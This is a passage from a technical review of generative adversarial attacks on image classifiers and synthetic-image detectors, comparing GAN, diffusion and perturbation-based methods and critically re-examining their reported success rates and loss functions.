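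A large enough pixel perturbation can also defeat a certified classifier, so Song and colleagues compared how noticeable the two attacks were. They raised PGD's per-pixel limit to 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other, so that it succeeded about as often as their search. When shown an adversarial image beside a real digit, people identified the PGD image 92.9% of the time for the first classifier and 87.6% for the second. They identified the generated image less often, 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, but still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

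The images transferred poorly. Song and colleagues tested a normally trained classifier on images that had fooled an adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture and that people had labelled as intended. It labelled 95.1% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% of ordinary test digits. When the search could also add pixel noise of up to 0.3 to the generated image, accuracy fell to 78.3%, so much of the transfer in that version seems to come from an ordinary perturbation.

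A better generator makes the labels more reliable. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) searched the internal variables of StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed photographs. Some of these variables control layout and style, and others control fine detail. The search can start from random noise or from variables that reproduce a real photograph. It usually needed two to ten steps, and people gave the intended label to 99.2% of the results. The target classifiers in this test had no defence, which probably helped, because undefended classifiers take fewer steps to fool and a shorter search changes the image less.

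### Changing the generator's weights

The alternative is to change the generator so that ordinary noise produces adversarial images directly. Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, added a fooling loss to the usual training of a class-conditional GAN. The loss includes only images that don't yet fool the target classifier. When Tsai included all images, 1s and 7s meant to be classified as "2" developed spots at both ends and began to resemble 2s.

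Tsai's generator fooled the public classifier of the MNIST challenge 64.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the best PGD attack. Tsai concedes that the comparison is unfair, because PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.3 and the generator had no such limit. The paper includes sample images for readers to judge but no human labels.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, describe their system as the first to produce adversarial examples directly from any input noise, though Tsai's came earlier. They train it in two stages. The first produces an ordinary class-conditional generator, G₀. The second makes a copy, G, and trains only the copy, to minimise

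$$\alpha\,H\big(f(G(z,y)),\,t\big)+\beta\,\big\|G_0(z,y)+\rho-G(z,y)\big\|_2$$

averaged over z. H is the cross-entropy for the wrong label t, and ρ is a little random noise. The second term keeps each adversarial image close to the one that G₀ makes from the same z.

The system is therefore nearer to a perturbation attack than the paper's phrase "non-constrained adversarial examples" suggests. G₀ supplies an original, and G learns to redraw it with a soft penalty on the L2 distance. These are the error rates on four MNIST classifiers that had undergone adversarial training with PGD:

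| Target classifier | PGD, limit 0.3 | Search of Song and colleagues | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| Model B | 36.2% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| Model C | 9.6% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| Model D | 81.1% | 44.5% | 99.7% |

Wang and colleagues report no human labelling, so the last two columns count every image whose predicted label differs from the intended one, including any that the generator drew badly. They also ran the search on MNIST with λ₂ set to zero, which removes the term meant to preserve the intended class.

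AT-GAN made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, while the search took at least two and a half minutes. But FGSM took only 0.3 seconds, and AT-GAN's time doesn't include training.

The paper also argues that, under ideal conditions, AT-GAN's images follow almost the same distribution as real data. Its results rule this out for the trained system, because a normally trained Model A mislabels 0.9% of real digits and 98.7% of AT-GAN's. If the two distributions were nearly the same and the intended labels were correct, the error rates would be nearly the same. In the proof, the distance between G and G₀ shrinks to zero, but at zero distance G makes only ordinary images and the attack disappears.

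### Fine-tuning with human checks

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) keep the GAN's discriminator instead of using AT-GAN's distance penalty, so the generator's images can change by any amount as long as they stay realistic. When Dunn and colleagues trained a GAN from scratch on the sum of the ordinary GAN loss and a loss for fooling the classifier, the two losses came to conflict, with gradients pointing in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a fully trained GAN reduced the conflict.

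Their fine-tuning loss multiplies the two parts instead of adding them:

$$s(\ell_{\text{GAN}})\cdot s(\ell_{\text{fool}}),\qquad s(\ell)=\begin{cases}1+e^{\ell}&\text{if }\ell\le 0\\ 2+\ell&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The fooling loss is the margin by which the intended class outscores every other class. At a margin of 2, s has a slope of 1, so training strongly favors lowering the margin. At −3, when the classifier is clearly wrong, the slope is only 0.05, so lowering the margin further changes s very little.

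Even so, the fooling objective dominated training, so almost all the images soon fooled the classifier but looked noticeably unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore used the combined loss on only a fraction μ of the training steps, usually 10%, and the ordinary GAN loss on the rest.

Among generated images that fooled a certified MNIST classifier, people gave the intended label to 80% of those from the fine-tuned GAN and 66% of those from a GAN without fine-tuning. The percentages cover only images that appear to fool the classifier, and these include images in which the generator drew the wrong digit. Suppose an ordinary GAN draws the wrong digit in 2 images out of 100, and the classifier misclassifies 4 of the good ones. Only 4 of the 6 apparent successes are then real. Fine-tuning increases the number of well-drawn digits that the classifier misclassifies, so the generator's mistakes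 make up a smaller share of the apparent successes.

Dunn and colleagues also asked people to pick the generated image from a set of ten. People missed the fine-tuned GAN's images about 50% of the time, whereas they would miss perfectly realistic images 90% of the time. They missed images from the GAN without fine-tuning 53% of the time, so most of the lost realism came from the GAN itself.

The generators produced no 0 that the classifier labelled "1", a pair on which Baluja and Fischer's strictest ATN had also failed. Transfer rates to other classifiers ranged from 1.3% to 67.8%, and depended more on the classifier being tested than on the one the generator had trained against.

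Changing the generator's weights should help most when the classifier's owner responds to the attack. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the GAN, added 80,000 of its images to the classifier's training set, and retrained the classifier. After 30 rounds, a newly fine-tuned GAN could still fool it. The same defence quickly stopped the search of Song and colleagues, whose fixed generator can produce only the kinds of images it learned before the attack. In 2021, Poursaeed and colleagues similarly found that training an MNIST classifier on images from that search raised its accuracy on them from 12.8% to 84.5%.

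The 30 rounds used a μ of 40%, which gives realism less weight, and people did not label the images. Some of the later successes could therefore be badly drawn digits.

The method also worked on ImageNet with BigGAN, a large pretrained generator, but image quality fell sharply. After 40 steps of fine-tuning, more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier in an untargeted attack. Targeted attacks took around 100 steps to reach a success rate above 10%, and the Inception Score, a standard automatic measure of image quality, typically fell from 70 to 12.

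### CGAN-F and CGAN-Adv

Yu, Song and Lu (2019), in *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, built one generator that draws the adversarial image directly and another that draws an image together with a perturbation for it. Neither reads a real picture:

| | CGAN-F | CGAN-Adv |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Noise and a class label | Noise and a class label |
| Output | One adversarial image | An image x′ and a perturbation δ, blended into one picture |
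| Loss | GAN loss and fooling loss | The same, plus a penalty on the size of δ and a discriminator loss on the blend |
| Results on clothing pictures | Good for similar shapes, such as pullover and coat, but poor for trousers and sneakers | More detail survives, such as shirt patterns |

CGAN-Adv blends its two outputs, an image x′ and a perturbation δ, as (x′ + pδ)/(1 + p). With p = 0.25, the result is 80% image and 20% perturbation. As in AT-GAN, the adversarial image has an original to stay close to, but CGAN-Adv generates both from the same noise in a single pass.

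Yu and colleagues base the comparison on sample images and give neither a table of success rates nor a human study. They report that CGAN-Adv takes 13 milliseconds per image and FGSM takes 53. But Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.3 milliseconds for FGSM, so the gap between 13 and 53 probably comes more from the programs and hardware than from the methods.

### What the success rates count

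These papers define "success" as different fractions. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images of digits, the classifier gives 600 of them a label other than the intended one, and people confirm the intended label for 480 of those 600.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier disagrees with the intended label (Tsai; Wang and colleagues) | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| People confirm the label, among images that fool the classifier (Song and colleagues; Dunn and colleagues) | 480 / 600 | 80% |
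| Generated images that are truly adversarial | 480 / 1,000 | 48% |

None of these can be compared with a success rate under a perturbation budget. An attack with a budget has to work on the images it is given, and it fails on a clearly written 3 if it cannot move that image across the decision boundary within ε. A generator can draw an easier 3 instead, and the attacker can discard the images that don't work.

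The changes are also larger. Dunn and colleagues picked ten generated digits that looked like training images and measured how far each was from its closest match. The smallest L∞ distance was 0.84, while the certified classifier's guarantee covers distances up to 0.1. L∞ exaggerates the difference, since moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, but the images still lie far outside any usual budget. Because the guarantee doesn't cover such images, a success rate of 88.8% against a classifier with a certified error of at most 5.8% does not contradict the certificate, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

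### Diffusion models and detectors of synthetic images

Newer attacks mostly replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image appears. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which applies the idea to depth images from laser scanners, attributes the change to diffusion models' better image quality. The attacker can steer the denoising process without changing the model's weights. *ScoreAdv* (2025), for example, shifts the image towards the wrong label at every step.

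Detectors of synthetic images are now a common target, and attacking them avoids the labelling problem. Every image a generator produces is synthetic, so a detector that classifies one as real is wrong, and nobody has to check what the image shows. People are still needed to judge the image's quality.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes an attack closely related to the search by Song and colleagues. Given a text prompt and starting noise, the attack keeps the diffusion model fixed and searches for noise that produces an image the detector classifies as real. The detectors caught the images made from the original noise for all 1,000 prompts, but the search consistently found noise whose images they misclassified.

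*PolyJuice Makes It Real* (2025) also takes a prompt and noise but needs only the detector's "real" or "fake" outputs. From a set of queries and their outputs, the attacker computes directions in the image generator's internal space that make "real" more likely, then reuses them for any prompt. The attack works without retraining the generator or running a search for each image.

In *Tricker*, by contrast, the attacker trains a network that takes a finished synthetic image as input. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) train this network to redraw the image so that a frozen detector classifies it as real, with a penalty on the average pixel change. The design is close to Baluja and Fischer's redrawing ATN. Across 20 pairs of detector and image source, the average share of fakes detected fell from about 90% to 0.71%.

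Training took less than two and a half hours on average, and each image then took 13 milliseconds. With training time included, the method becomes faster than a per-image attack after altering between 608 and 7,956 images, depending on the detector and the attack it is compared with.

*Tricker* is less reliable outside its training conditions. Detectors it had not trained against caught 68% of its images on average, compared with 46% for the better of two per-image attacks. Transfer between detectors also depended heavily on direction. A network trained against the detector RINE cut GramNet's detection rate to 6%, while one trained against GramNet left RINE's at 96%. Even the detector used in training caught 32% of the images after ordinary JPEG compression, up from 0.71%.

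Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, again attack ordinary classifiers by searching, without training a network. A frozen encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion compresses a photograph into a latent code, a smaller array of numbers. The attack then adjusts that code for 150 steps so that the decoded picture fools a surrogate classifier even after random resizing and cropping. The pictures fooled nine classifiers, including the surrogate, at average rates of 89.9% to 98.4%, depending on the surrogate.

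Shaar and colleagues set a pixel limit of 16 out of 255 but enforce it only through a penalty, and their quality figures show that the images exceed it. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average signal-to-noise ratio was 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 out of 255. Changing every value by the full 16 would give a ratio of 24.0 decibels. Eight people judging single images took 19% of the attacked images for originals, compared with 91.5% of the untouched ones. Larger and more uniform human tests would make such results easier to compare. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a standard procedure for these tests and applies it to three diffusion-based attacks, with 50 annotations each.

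## Generative Adversarial Perturbations, trained with both kinds of input

The attacks with a perturbation budget described so far mostly differ in their classifiers, limits or measures. Poursaeed and colleagues remove many of these differences in Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP) by training similar generators with photographs and with noise as input, against the same classifiers and with the same L∞ limit of 10 out of 255. Their results therefore give some idea of how much an attack improves when its generator takes the photograph as input.

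### Two architectures and one noise image

GAP uses two generator architectures, both borrowed from programs that translate one kind of image into another. The U-Net shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. Skip connections copy the output of the shrinking stages to the enlarging stages, so edges and other fine detail can bypass the narrow middle. The ResNet generator has several shrinking layers, a chain of residual blocks, and several enlarging layers. Each residual block computes a correction and adds it to its own input. The ResNet generator did better in most experiments. Poursaeed and colleagues used it for most image-conditioned attacks and for universal perturbations under L∞. They used the U-Net for universal perturbations under L2.

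These networks take an image as input, so the noise has the shape of one. Each value of the noise image Z is a random number between 0 and 1. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 such values, compared with 100 for a UAN and ten for NAG. Replacing Z with a photograph gives an image-conditioned generator without changing the layers.

Poursaeed and colleagues keep the same Z throughout training, so this is a fixed-noise generator, and its best possible loss obeys

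$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(f(x+s(G_\theta(Z)))\big)\ \ge\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta)\big)$$

This leaves out the clipping of pixel values. The right side is the loss of the best directly optimised perturbation. Adjusting network weights instead of pixels may make a good δ easier or harder to find, but it can't produce a better δ than that one. Poursaeed and colleagues write that changing the input pattern would give diverse perturbations, but training on one Z gives no reason to expect another Z to work, and they report no test of this. This matters little for comparing the two kinds of input, since Hayes and Danezis got nearly the same error rates from fixed and fresh noise.

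Under L∞, GAP scales down the whole perturbation if any value exceeds the limit, so one large value weakens all the others. With a limit of 10, a single value of 40 shrinks the others from 10 to 2.5, whereas limiting each value separately would leave them at 10. A generator therefore makes full use of the limit only if it spreads large values over the picture. GAP's universal perturbations had large values spread over the picture under L∞. Under L2, one of them had a bird-like shape in the top left corner.

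### The logarithm in the loss

For an untargeted attack, GAP's fooling loss is the negative logarithm of the cross-entropy H:

$$\ell=-\log H=-\log(-\log p_c)$$

where p_c is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label c after the attack. For a targeted attack, the loss is log(−log p_t), with t as the target class. A third version, for untargeted attacks, uses the targeted formula but sets t to the class that the classifier considered least likely for the original picture.

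The extra logarithm changes which pictures influence training most. With p for the probability in the formula, the derivative with respect to that label's logit has size (1 − p)/(−log p), compared with 1 − p for ordinary cross-entropy:

| Probability p | Cross-entropy | GAP's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to pictures with a low p, and GAP's loss gives the most to pictures with a high p.

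In an untargeted attack on the correct label, a p of 0.99 means the attack has failed on that picture. The logarithm gives more weight to such pictures, much as NAG's loss does, and less to pictures the classifier already gets badly wrong. In *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) deal with the same problem by capping each picture's cross-entropy at 9, so that no single picture dominates.

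In a targeted attack, a p of 0.99 means that the attack has already succeeded, so the logarithm shifts weight towards pictures that no longer need improving. The least-likely-class loss has the same drawback. Both cases assume that the logarithm applies to each picture separately, as the formulas are written. If it applied to a batch average, it would only rescale the whole batch's gradient.

### What the picture should add

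Let h be any rule that gives each picture x a perturbation h(x) within the budget, and let R(h) be its fooling rate. A universal perturbation is the special case in which h(x) is the same δ for every picture. The best rule of any kind therefore does at least as well as the best universal perturbation:

$$\max_h R(h)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\{f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\}\Big]\ \ge\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf 1\{f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\}\big]$$

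The symbol **1** equals one when the label changes and zero otherwise. On the left, the attacker chooses δ after seeing the picture, and on the right, before seeing it. If there are four pictures and only two possible perturbations, A and B, where A fools the first three pictures and B fools the last two, then the best universal perturbation reaches 75%, while an attacker who can choose for each picture reaches 100%. The same argument applies to targeted attacks when the condition is f(x + δ) = t.

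The inequality compares the best possible attacks, but a trained generator can fall short of them. Training may reach a poor solution, or the generator may do worse on new images than on its training set.

The ResNet generator is also limited because its convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position. Without using the input image, it could produce little more than a plain colour or a small repeating texture, apart from effects at the borders. The noise image Z varies from place to place, so the same filters can produce different patterns in different places. An image-conditioned ResNet generator may therefore be unable to reproduce the best universal perturbation exactly.

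### The results under one limit

These are the results at an L∞ limit of 10:

| Attack | Target network | Fixed noise | Image | Gain from the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, ten classes | Inception-v3 | 52.0% | 89.1% | 37.1 points |
| Untargeted | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% | −2.9 |
| Untargeted | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% | 4.0 |
| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% | 15.6 |
| Targeted segmentation | FCN-8s | 92.1% | 96.3% | 4.2 |

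The image-conditioned generator did better in every comparison except VGG-16.

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, car or building. The attacker wants the network, FCN-8s, to output one chosen label map for every street photograph, and the success rate is the share of pixels that get the chosen label. Conditioning the generator on the image raised the success rate by 7.5 points at a perturbation limit of 5, but by only 1.0 at a limit of 20, where the universal perturbation already reached 97.2%. Street scenes share much of their layout, which probably makes it easier for one perturbation to work on all of them.

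Poursaeed and colleagues evaluate untargeted attacks on segmentation by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. A lower value means a stronger attack. At a limit of 10, the universal perturbation reduced it to 4.0% and the image-conditioned generator reduced it to 2.1%.

### Why the universal perturbation won on VGG-16

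The choice of test pictures can't explain the reversal, because with 50,000 validation pictures each fooling rate has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Variation between training runs could matter more, but the paper gives only one fooling rate per setting.

The two generators also seem to have been trained with different losses. According to the published paper, the universal results on VGG-16 and VGG-19 come from the least-likely-class loss. For untargeted image-conditioned attacks, the published paper lists both that loss and the one based on the correct label, while Poursaeed and colleagues' first version lists only the correct-label loss. The fooling rates for these attacks are the same in both versions.

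Changing the loss can shift the fooling rate by more than 2.9 points. In the first version, the universal perturbation for Inception-v3 had a fooling rate of 79.2%. The published version reached 82.7% with a logit-based loss like Carlini and Wagner's. If nothing else changed, the new loss added 3.5 points.

Later work showed that both VGG results were far from the best possible. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) optimised a single perturbation directly, without a generator and under the same limit. Liu and colleagues improved on this by combining the gradients from several small batches before each update. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made training harder by adjusting the classifier's weights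 and the images to lower the classification loss before updating δ against the adjusted versions.

| Attack, L∞ limit of 10 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| GAP, image-conditioned | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| GAP, fixed noise | 83.7% | 80.1% |
| Direct, Zhang, Benz and colleagues | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Direct, Liu and colleagues | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Direct, Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Since one perturbation can fool VGG-16 on 98.4% of pictures, the best possible image-conditioned attack must reach at least 98.4%. GAP's image-conditioned generator fell at least 17.6 points short, so a difference of 2.9 points between two poorly optimised attacks is weak evidence about the effect of their inputs. Even with a limit of 13, the image-conditioned generator fooled VGG-16 on only 88.5% of pictures, less than any of the direct perturbations achieved with a limit of 10.

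Liu and colleagues describe one way training can go wrong even with a suitable objective. Many direct attacks keep only the sign of each gradient. If a pixel's gradient is 0.70 in one step and −0.01 in the next, the two signs cancel, although the first gradient was far stronger. Larger batches make the gradients steadier, but very large ones reduced the fooling rate. GAP updates network weights and doesn't take signs of pixel gradients, so this problem doesn't apply to it directly, but it shows how much the result can depend on the optimisation method.

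### Why targeted attacks gain the most

In an untargeted attack, a single pattern can make the classifier give different pictures different labels, or give most of them the label that is easiest to reach. A targeted pattern has to make the classifier give every picture the same prescribed label.

To examine how one pattern can do this, Zhang, Benz and colleagues ran a picture, a perturbation and their sum through VGG-19 separately and measured how closely the logits correlated. For a picture of a lorikeet and a universal perturbation targeting "sea lion", the logits of the sum correlated at 0.95 with those of the perturbation and 0.06 with those of the picture, so the classifier responded almost as if the picture were noise. With a targeted PGD perturbation computed for that picture, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.62, so the perturbation worked mainly in combination with the picture.

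Some pictures keep their label even after a universal perturbation is added. In *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues added the sea lion perturbation to a photograph of a pineapple, and the classifier still labeled it a pineapple with 99.9% confidence. An image-conditioned generator can produce a different perturbation for such a picture, which a universal attack cannot do.

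The size of the gain also depends on how often the universal attack fails. On Inception-v3, the untargeted universal perturbation failed on 17.3% of pictures, so the gain could not exceed 17.3 points. Conditioning the generator on the image reduced that failure rate by a factor of ten, to 1.7%. In the targeted attack, it reduced the failure rate from 48.0% to 10.9%, a factor of 4.4. The targeted gain is larger in percentage points but smaller as a proportion of failures.

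The choice of target classes matters as well. Poursaeed and colleagues sampled ten classes at random but don't say whether both generators had the same ten. Their paper and *Supplementary Material for Generative Adversarial Perturbations* together give both success rates for six classes:

| Target class | Fixed noise | Image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | 89.3% | 98.1% | 8.8 points |
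| Soccer ball | 74.1% | 91.3% | 17.2 |
| Chain | 64.9% | 89.7% | 24.8 |
| Knot | 63.6% | 95.0% | 31.4 |
| Teapot | 62.2% | 90.6% | 28.4 |
| Hamster | 60.0% | 87.4% | 27.4 |

The average gain here is 23 points, well below 37. A jigsaw puzzle is mostly a repeating texture, which may be easy to lay over any photograph. All six universal results are above the ten-class average of 52.0%, so the paper's examples probably overstate how well a universal perturbation works on a typical class.

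Better optimisation would close only part of this gap. For the target classes soccer ball and knot, Zhang, Benz and colleagues' directly optimised perturbations reached 77.9% and 67.8%, about 4 points above GAP's universal perturbations but 13 and 27 points below its image-conditioned generators. The evidence that conditioning on the image helps is therefore much stronger for targeted attacks than for untargeted attacks on the VGG classifiers.

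### Simple patterns from an image-conditioned generator

Poursaeed and colleagues remark that the untargeted image-conditioned generator settled on simple patterns, though these still contained features of the input images. In the first version of the paper, they describe its untargeted perturbations for segmentation as repetitive, and the segmentation network usually labelled the altered scenes as road or background. One would expect this repetition from a convolutional generator that relies only lightly on the input image.

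Blurring removes fine detail first, so broad, simple patterns like GAP's should survive it better. The results of Poursaeed and colleagues fit this explanation. At an L∞ limit of 16, the strongest blur they tried restored the correct label for 8.0% of the images that GAP had made the classifier mislabel, compared with 23.0% for an iterative version of FGSM.

A direct test would be to add the perturbation made for one picture to other pictures. If the fooling rate hardly fell, the generator would in effect have found a universal perturbation. Poursaeed and colleagues don't report this test, so we don't know how much of the 98.3% on Inception-v3 depends on matching each perturbation to its picture.

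### Transfer of the universal perturbations

Poursaeed and colleagues measured transfer only for untargeted universal perturbations, and under an L2 limit of 2,000, so these fooling rates can't be compared with the L∞ results:

| Trained against | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
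| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

The perturbations transferred well between the two VGG classifiers, which have similar architectures, but much less well between VGG and ResNet. The ResNet-152 perturbation was also weak on ResNet-152 itself, scoring 9 points below the 88.5% reached by the iterative attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Poor optimisation may therefore explain some of the ResNet-152 perturbation's poor transfer.

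Poursaeed and colleagues conclude that training against two classifiers improves transfer. On ResNet-152, the only classifier in the table that the joint generator had not trained against, the joint perturbation did 1.9 points better than one trained on VGG-16 alone and 5.1 points better than one trained on VGG-19 alone. But it did 3.4 points worse on VGG-16 and 4.8 points worse on VGG-19 than the perturbations trained specifically for those classifiers.

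A perturbation can also transfer to another model without reliably making that model predict the target class. Zhang, Benz and colleagues optimised a perturbation to make VGG-16 predict "sea lion". On VGG-19, the perturbation changed 83.0% of the predicted labels, but the model classified only 13.7% of the images as sea lions.

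## One fixed perturbation against an image-conditioned generator under equal losses

GAP's image-conditioned and fixed-noise generators often had different losses as well as different inputs, so it is hard to tell how much the image helped. The usual view is that it helps a good deal. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) states that generated perturbations outperform a directly optimised universal one, and *Dual-Flow* (2025) describes image-conditioned generators as often more flexible and effective. Weng and colleagues tested this by training both kinds of attack with the same losses, images and perturbation limit.

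Their "noise-based" attack optimises the perturbation directly, and their "generator-based" attack always uses an image-conditioned generator, which they chose because this type is more common. The experiment therefore doesn't test noise-driven generators such as the UAN and NAG.

### The design

Weng and colleagues trained every attack on 20,000 images from either ImageNet or COCO, using five passes in batches of 20, for a total of 5,000 updates. The L∞ limit was 10 out of 255, and the target classifiers were VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. All tests used ImageNet validation images.

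They trained the fixed perturbation δ as Zhang, Benz and colleagues did, averaging the gradient over a batch, updating the pixels of δ, and bringing δ back within the limit. They trained the generator as in GAP. They took the learning rates from the same two papers, 0.005 for the pixels and 0.002 for the generator's weights, so the settings may have suited some combinations of loss and method badly.

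### Six losses on one example

Suppose a classifier knows three classes and gives a picture the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. After the attack, the logits are 3, 2 and 0, so the classifier still answers "cat", with a probability of 0.71. These invented numbers are enough to compute five of the six losses:

| Loss | Calculation | Value | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy | ln 0.705, from the probability of cat | −0.35 | A less probable cat |
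| Relative cross-entropy | Subtract the old logits from the new to get (−1, 0, 1), apply softmax, take ln 0.090 for cat | −2.41 | A larger fall in cat's logit relative to the others |
| Least-likely class | −ln 0.035, from the probability of truck | 3.35 | A more probable truck |
| Margin | 3 − 2 | 1 | A smaller lead for cat over its closest rival |
| Cosine | Cosine similarity of (4, 2, −1) and (3, 2, 0) | 0.97 | Logits that point in a new direction |

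The sixth loss, feature activation, comes from Fast Feature Fool and does not use the logits. It is the negative logarithm of the product of the norms of the convolutional layers' outputs. If two layers have output norms of 20 and 30, the loss is −ln 600, or about −6.4. Minimizing it strengthens the activations whether or not the label changes.

The losses also differ in which pictures most affect training. As the comparison with NAG's loss showed, negative cross-entropy gives little weight to pictures that the classifier still labels confidently. The relative version, which comes from work on attacking unseen classifiers, largely avoids this. While the perturbation is close to zero, the old and new logits are nearly equal, so the softmax of their differences gives every class about the same probability. With 1,000 classes, the derivative with respect to the original label's logit is then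 about 0.999, however confident the classifier is.

The margin loss stops pushing once the rival class leads by a chosen amount. Weng and colleagues don't list this amount among their training settings. The cosine loss has no such cut-off, so it can keep pushing the logits away from their original direction after the predicted label has changed.

### Fooling rates on the classifiers used in training

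These are average fooling rates over the three target classifiers:

| Loss | Fixed, ImageNet | Generator, ImageNet | Gain | Fixed, COCO | Generator, COCO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 96.11% | 95.59% | −0.5 points | 95.56% | 96.07% | 0.5 points |
| Margin | 88.25% | 97.91% | 9.7 | 77.50% | 96.72% | 19.2 |
| Negative cross-entropy | 94.21% | 98.95% | 4.7 | 93.27% | 98.86% | 5.6 |
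| Relative cross-entropy | 94.20% | 98.49% | 4.3 | 93.96% | 95.85% | 1.9 |
| Least-likely class | 87.93% | 87.77% | −0.2 | 85.44% | 85.87% | 0.4 |
| Feature activation | 89.97% | 92.18% | 2.2 | 90.02% | 93.37% | 3.4 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that there is "no significant difference" between the two frameworks, but they report no significance test. Their conclusion is wrong for the margin loss, where they describe a "large gap", and doubtful for negative cross-entropy. They give only one figure per setting, but when Zhang, Benz and colleagues repeated a similar direct attack five times, the standard deviation of the fooling rate was at most 1.1 points on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Gaps of 4 points or more would be large by comparison, unless generators' results vary much more between runs.

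Conditioning on the image does not account for all of the margin gap. Zhang, Benz and colleagues optimised a fixed perturbation with nearly the same loss, and it did about 6 points better on VGG-16 and VGG-19 than the one in this experiment. The generator would lead their perturbation by only 4.7 points on VGG-16 and 3.6 on VGG-19, rather than about 10 on each. The strongest later direct attacks come within 1 to 2 points of the best generators here.

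The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of method. With ImageNet pictures, changing the loss moved the fixed perturbation's average by up to 8.2 points and the generator's by up to 11.2. Switching from the fixed perturbation to the generator under the same loss gained 3.4 points on average. If each method uses its best loss, the generator leads by 2.8 points, which cuts the share of pictures that survive the attack from 3.9% to 1.1%.

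On ResNet-50, the generator did clearly worse than the fixed perturbation with the cosine loss (89.4% against 94.8%) and the least-likely-class loss (76.4% against 84.8%). Since the best image-conditioned attack can't do worse than the best fixed one, the generator's training or architecture must have caused the gap. The same problem may have lowered its scores in the other rows, so the table probably understates how much conditioning on the image could help.

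The comparison also changes two things at once. The first attack optimizes the pixels of a single perturbation and applies it to every image, while the second trains the weights of a network that takes each image as input. A generator with the same layers but a fixed noise image as input would show how much of each gain comes from the network alone. Weng and colleagues describe this kind of generator but don't test it.

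### Targeted attacks reverse the order

Weng and colleagues also trained attacks for eight target classes. The white-box columns average the three classifiers, and the transfer columns average the results on DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18 after training against ResNet-50. All the figures here use ImageNet for training:

| Loss | Fixed, white-box | Generator, white-box | Fixed, transfer | Generator, transfer |
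|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 78.1% | 70.0% | 11.8% | 21.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 76.6% | 69.0% | 8.6% | 12.7% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 76.7% | 71.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The fixed perturbation outperformed the image-conditioned generator by 5 to 8 points on the classifiers used in training. In GAP's targeted experiment on Inception-v3, the image-conditioned generator was better by 37 points. The two experiments used different classifiers and target classes, but a reversal this large makes GAP's result look less general.

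The generator's shortfall was very uneven. With cross-entropy, it scored 54.7% on ResNet-50, against 73.2% for the fixed perturbation, but was slightly ahead on VGG-16, at 79.7% against 78.8%. A generator that ignored the image and always produced the fixed perturbation would also have scored 73.2% on ResNet-50, so 5,000 updates may have been too few for the trained generator to learn anything as good.

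Yet the ResNet-50 generators transferred better with every loss. Their perturbations evidently depended less on details of ResNet-50, though the experiment can't show whether this came from taking the image as input or from producing the perturbation with a network. After training against VGG-19, neither method made the other classifiers choose the target class more than 2% of the time on average.

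Independent evidence supports using the margin loss for targeted attacks with fixed perturbations. With "sea lion" as the target, Zhang, Benz and colleagues found it beat cross-entropy on all five classifiers they tried, by 2.2 to 4.9 points. They then changed the loss so that gradients flowed only through the target's logit, which gained another 2.5 points on VGG-16 but lost 3.2 on VGG-19. Small refinements of a loss don't seem to carry over reliably between classifiers.

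### Untargeted transfer and defended classifiers

For untargeted transfer, these are the average fooling rates on DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16:

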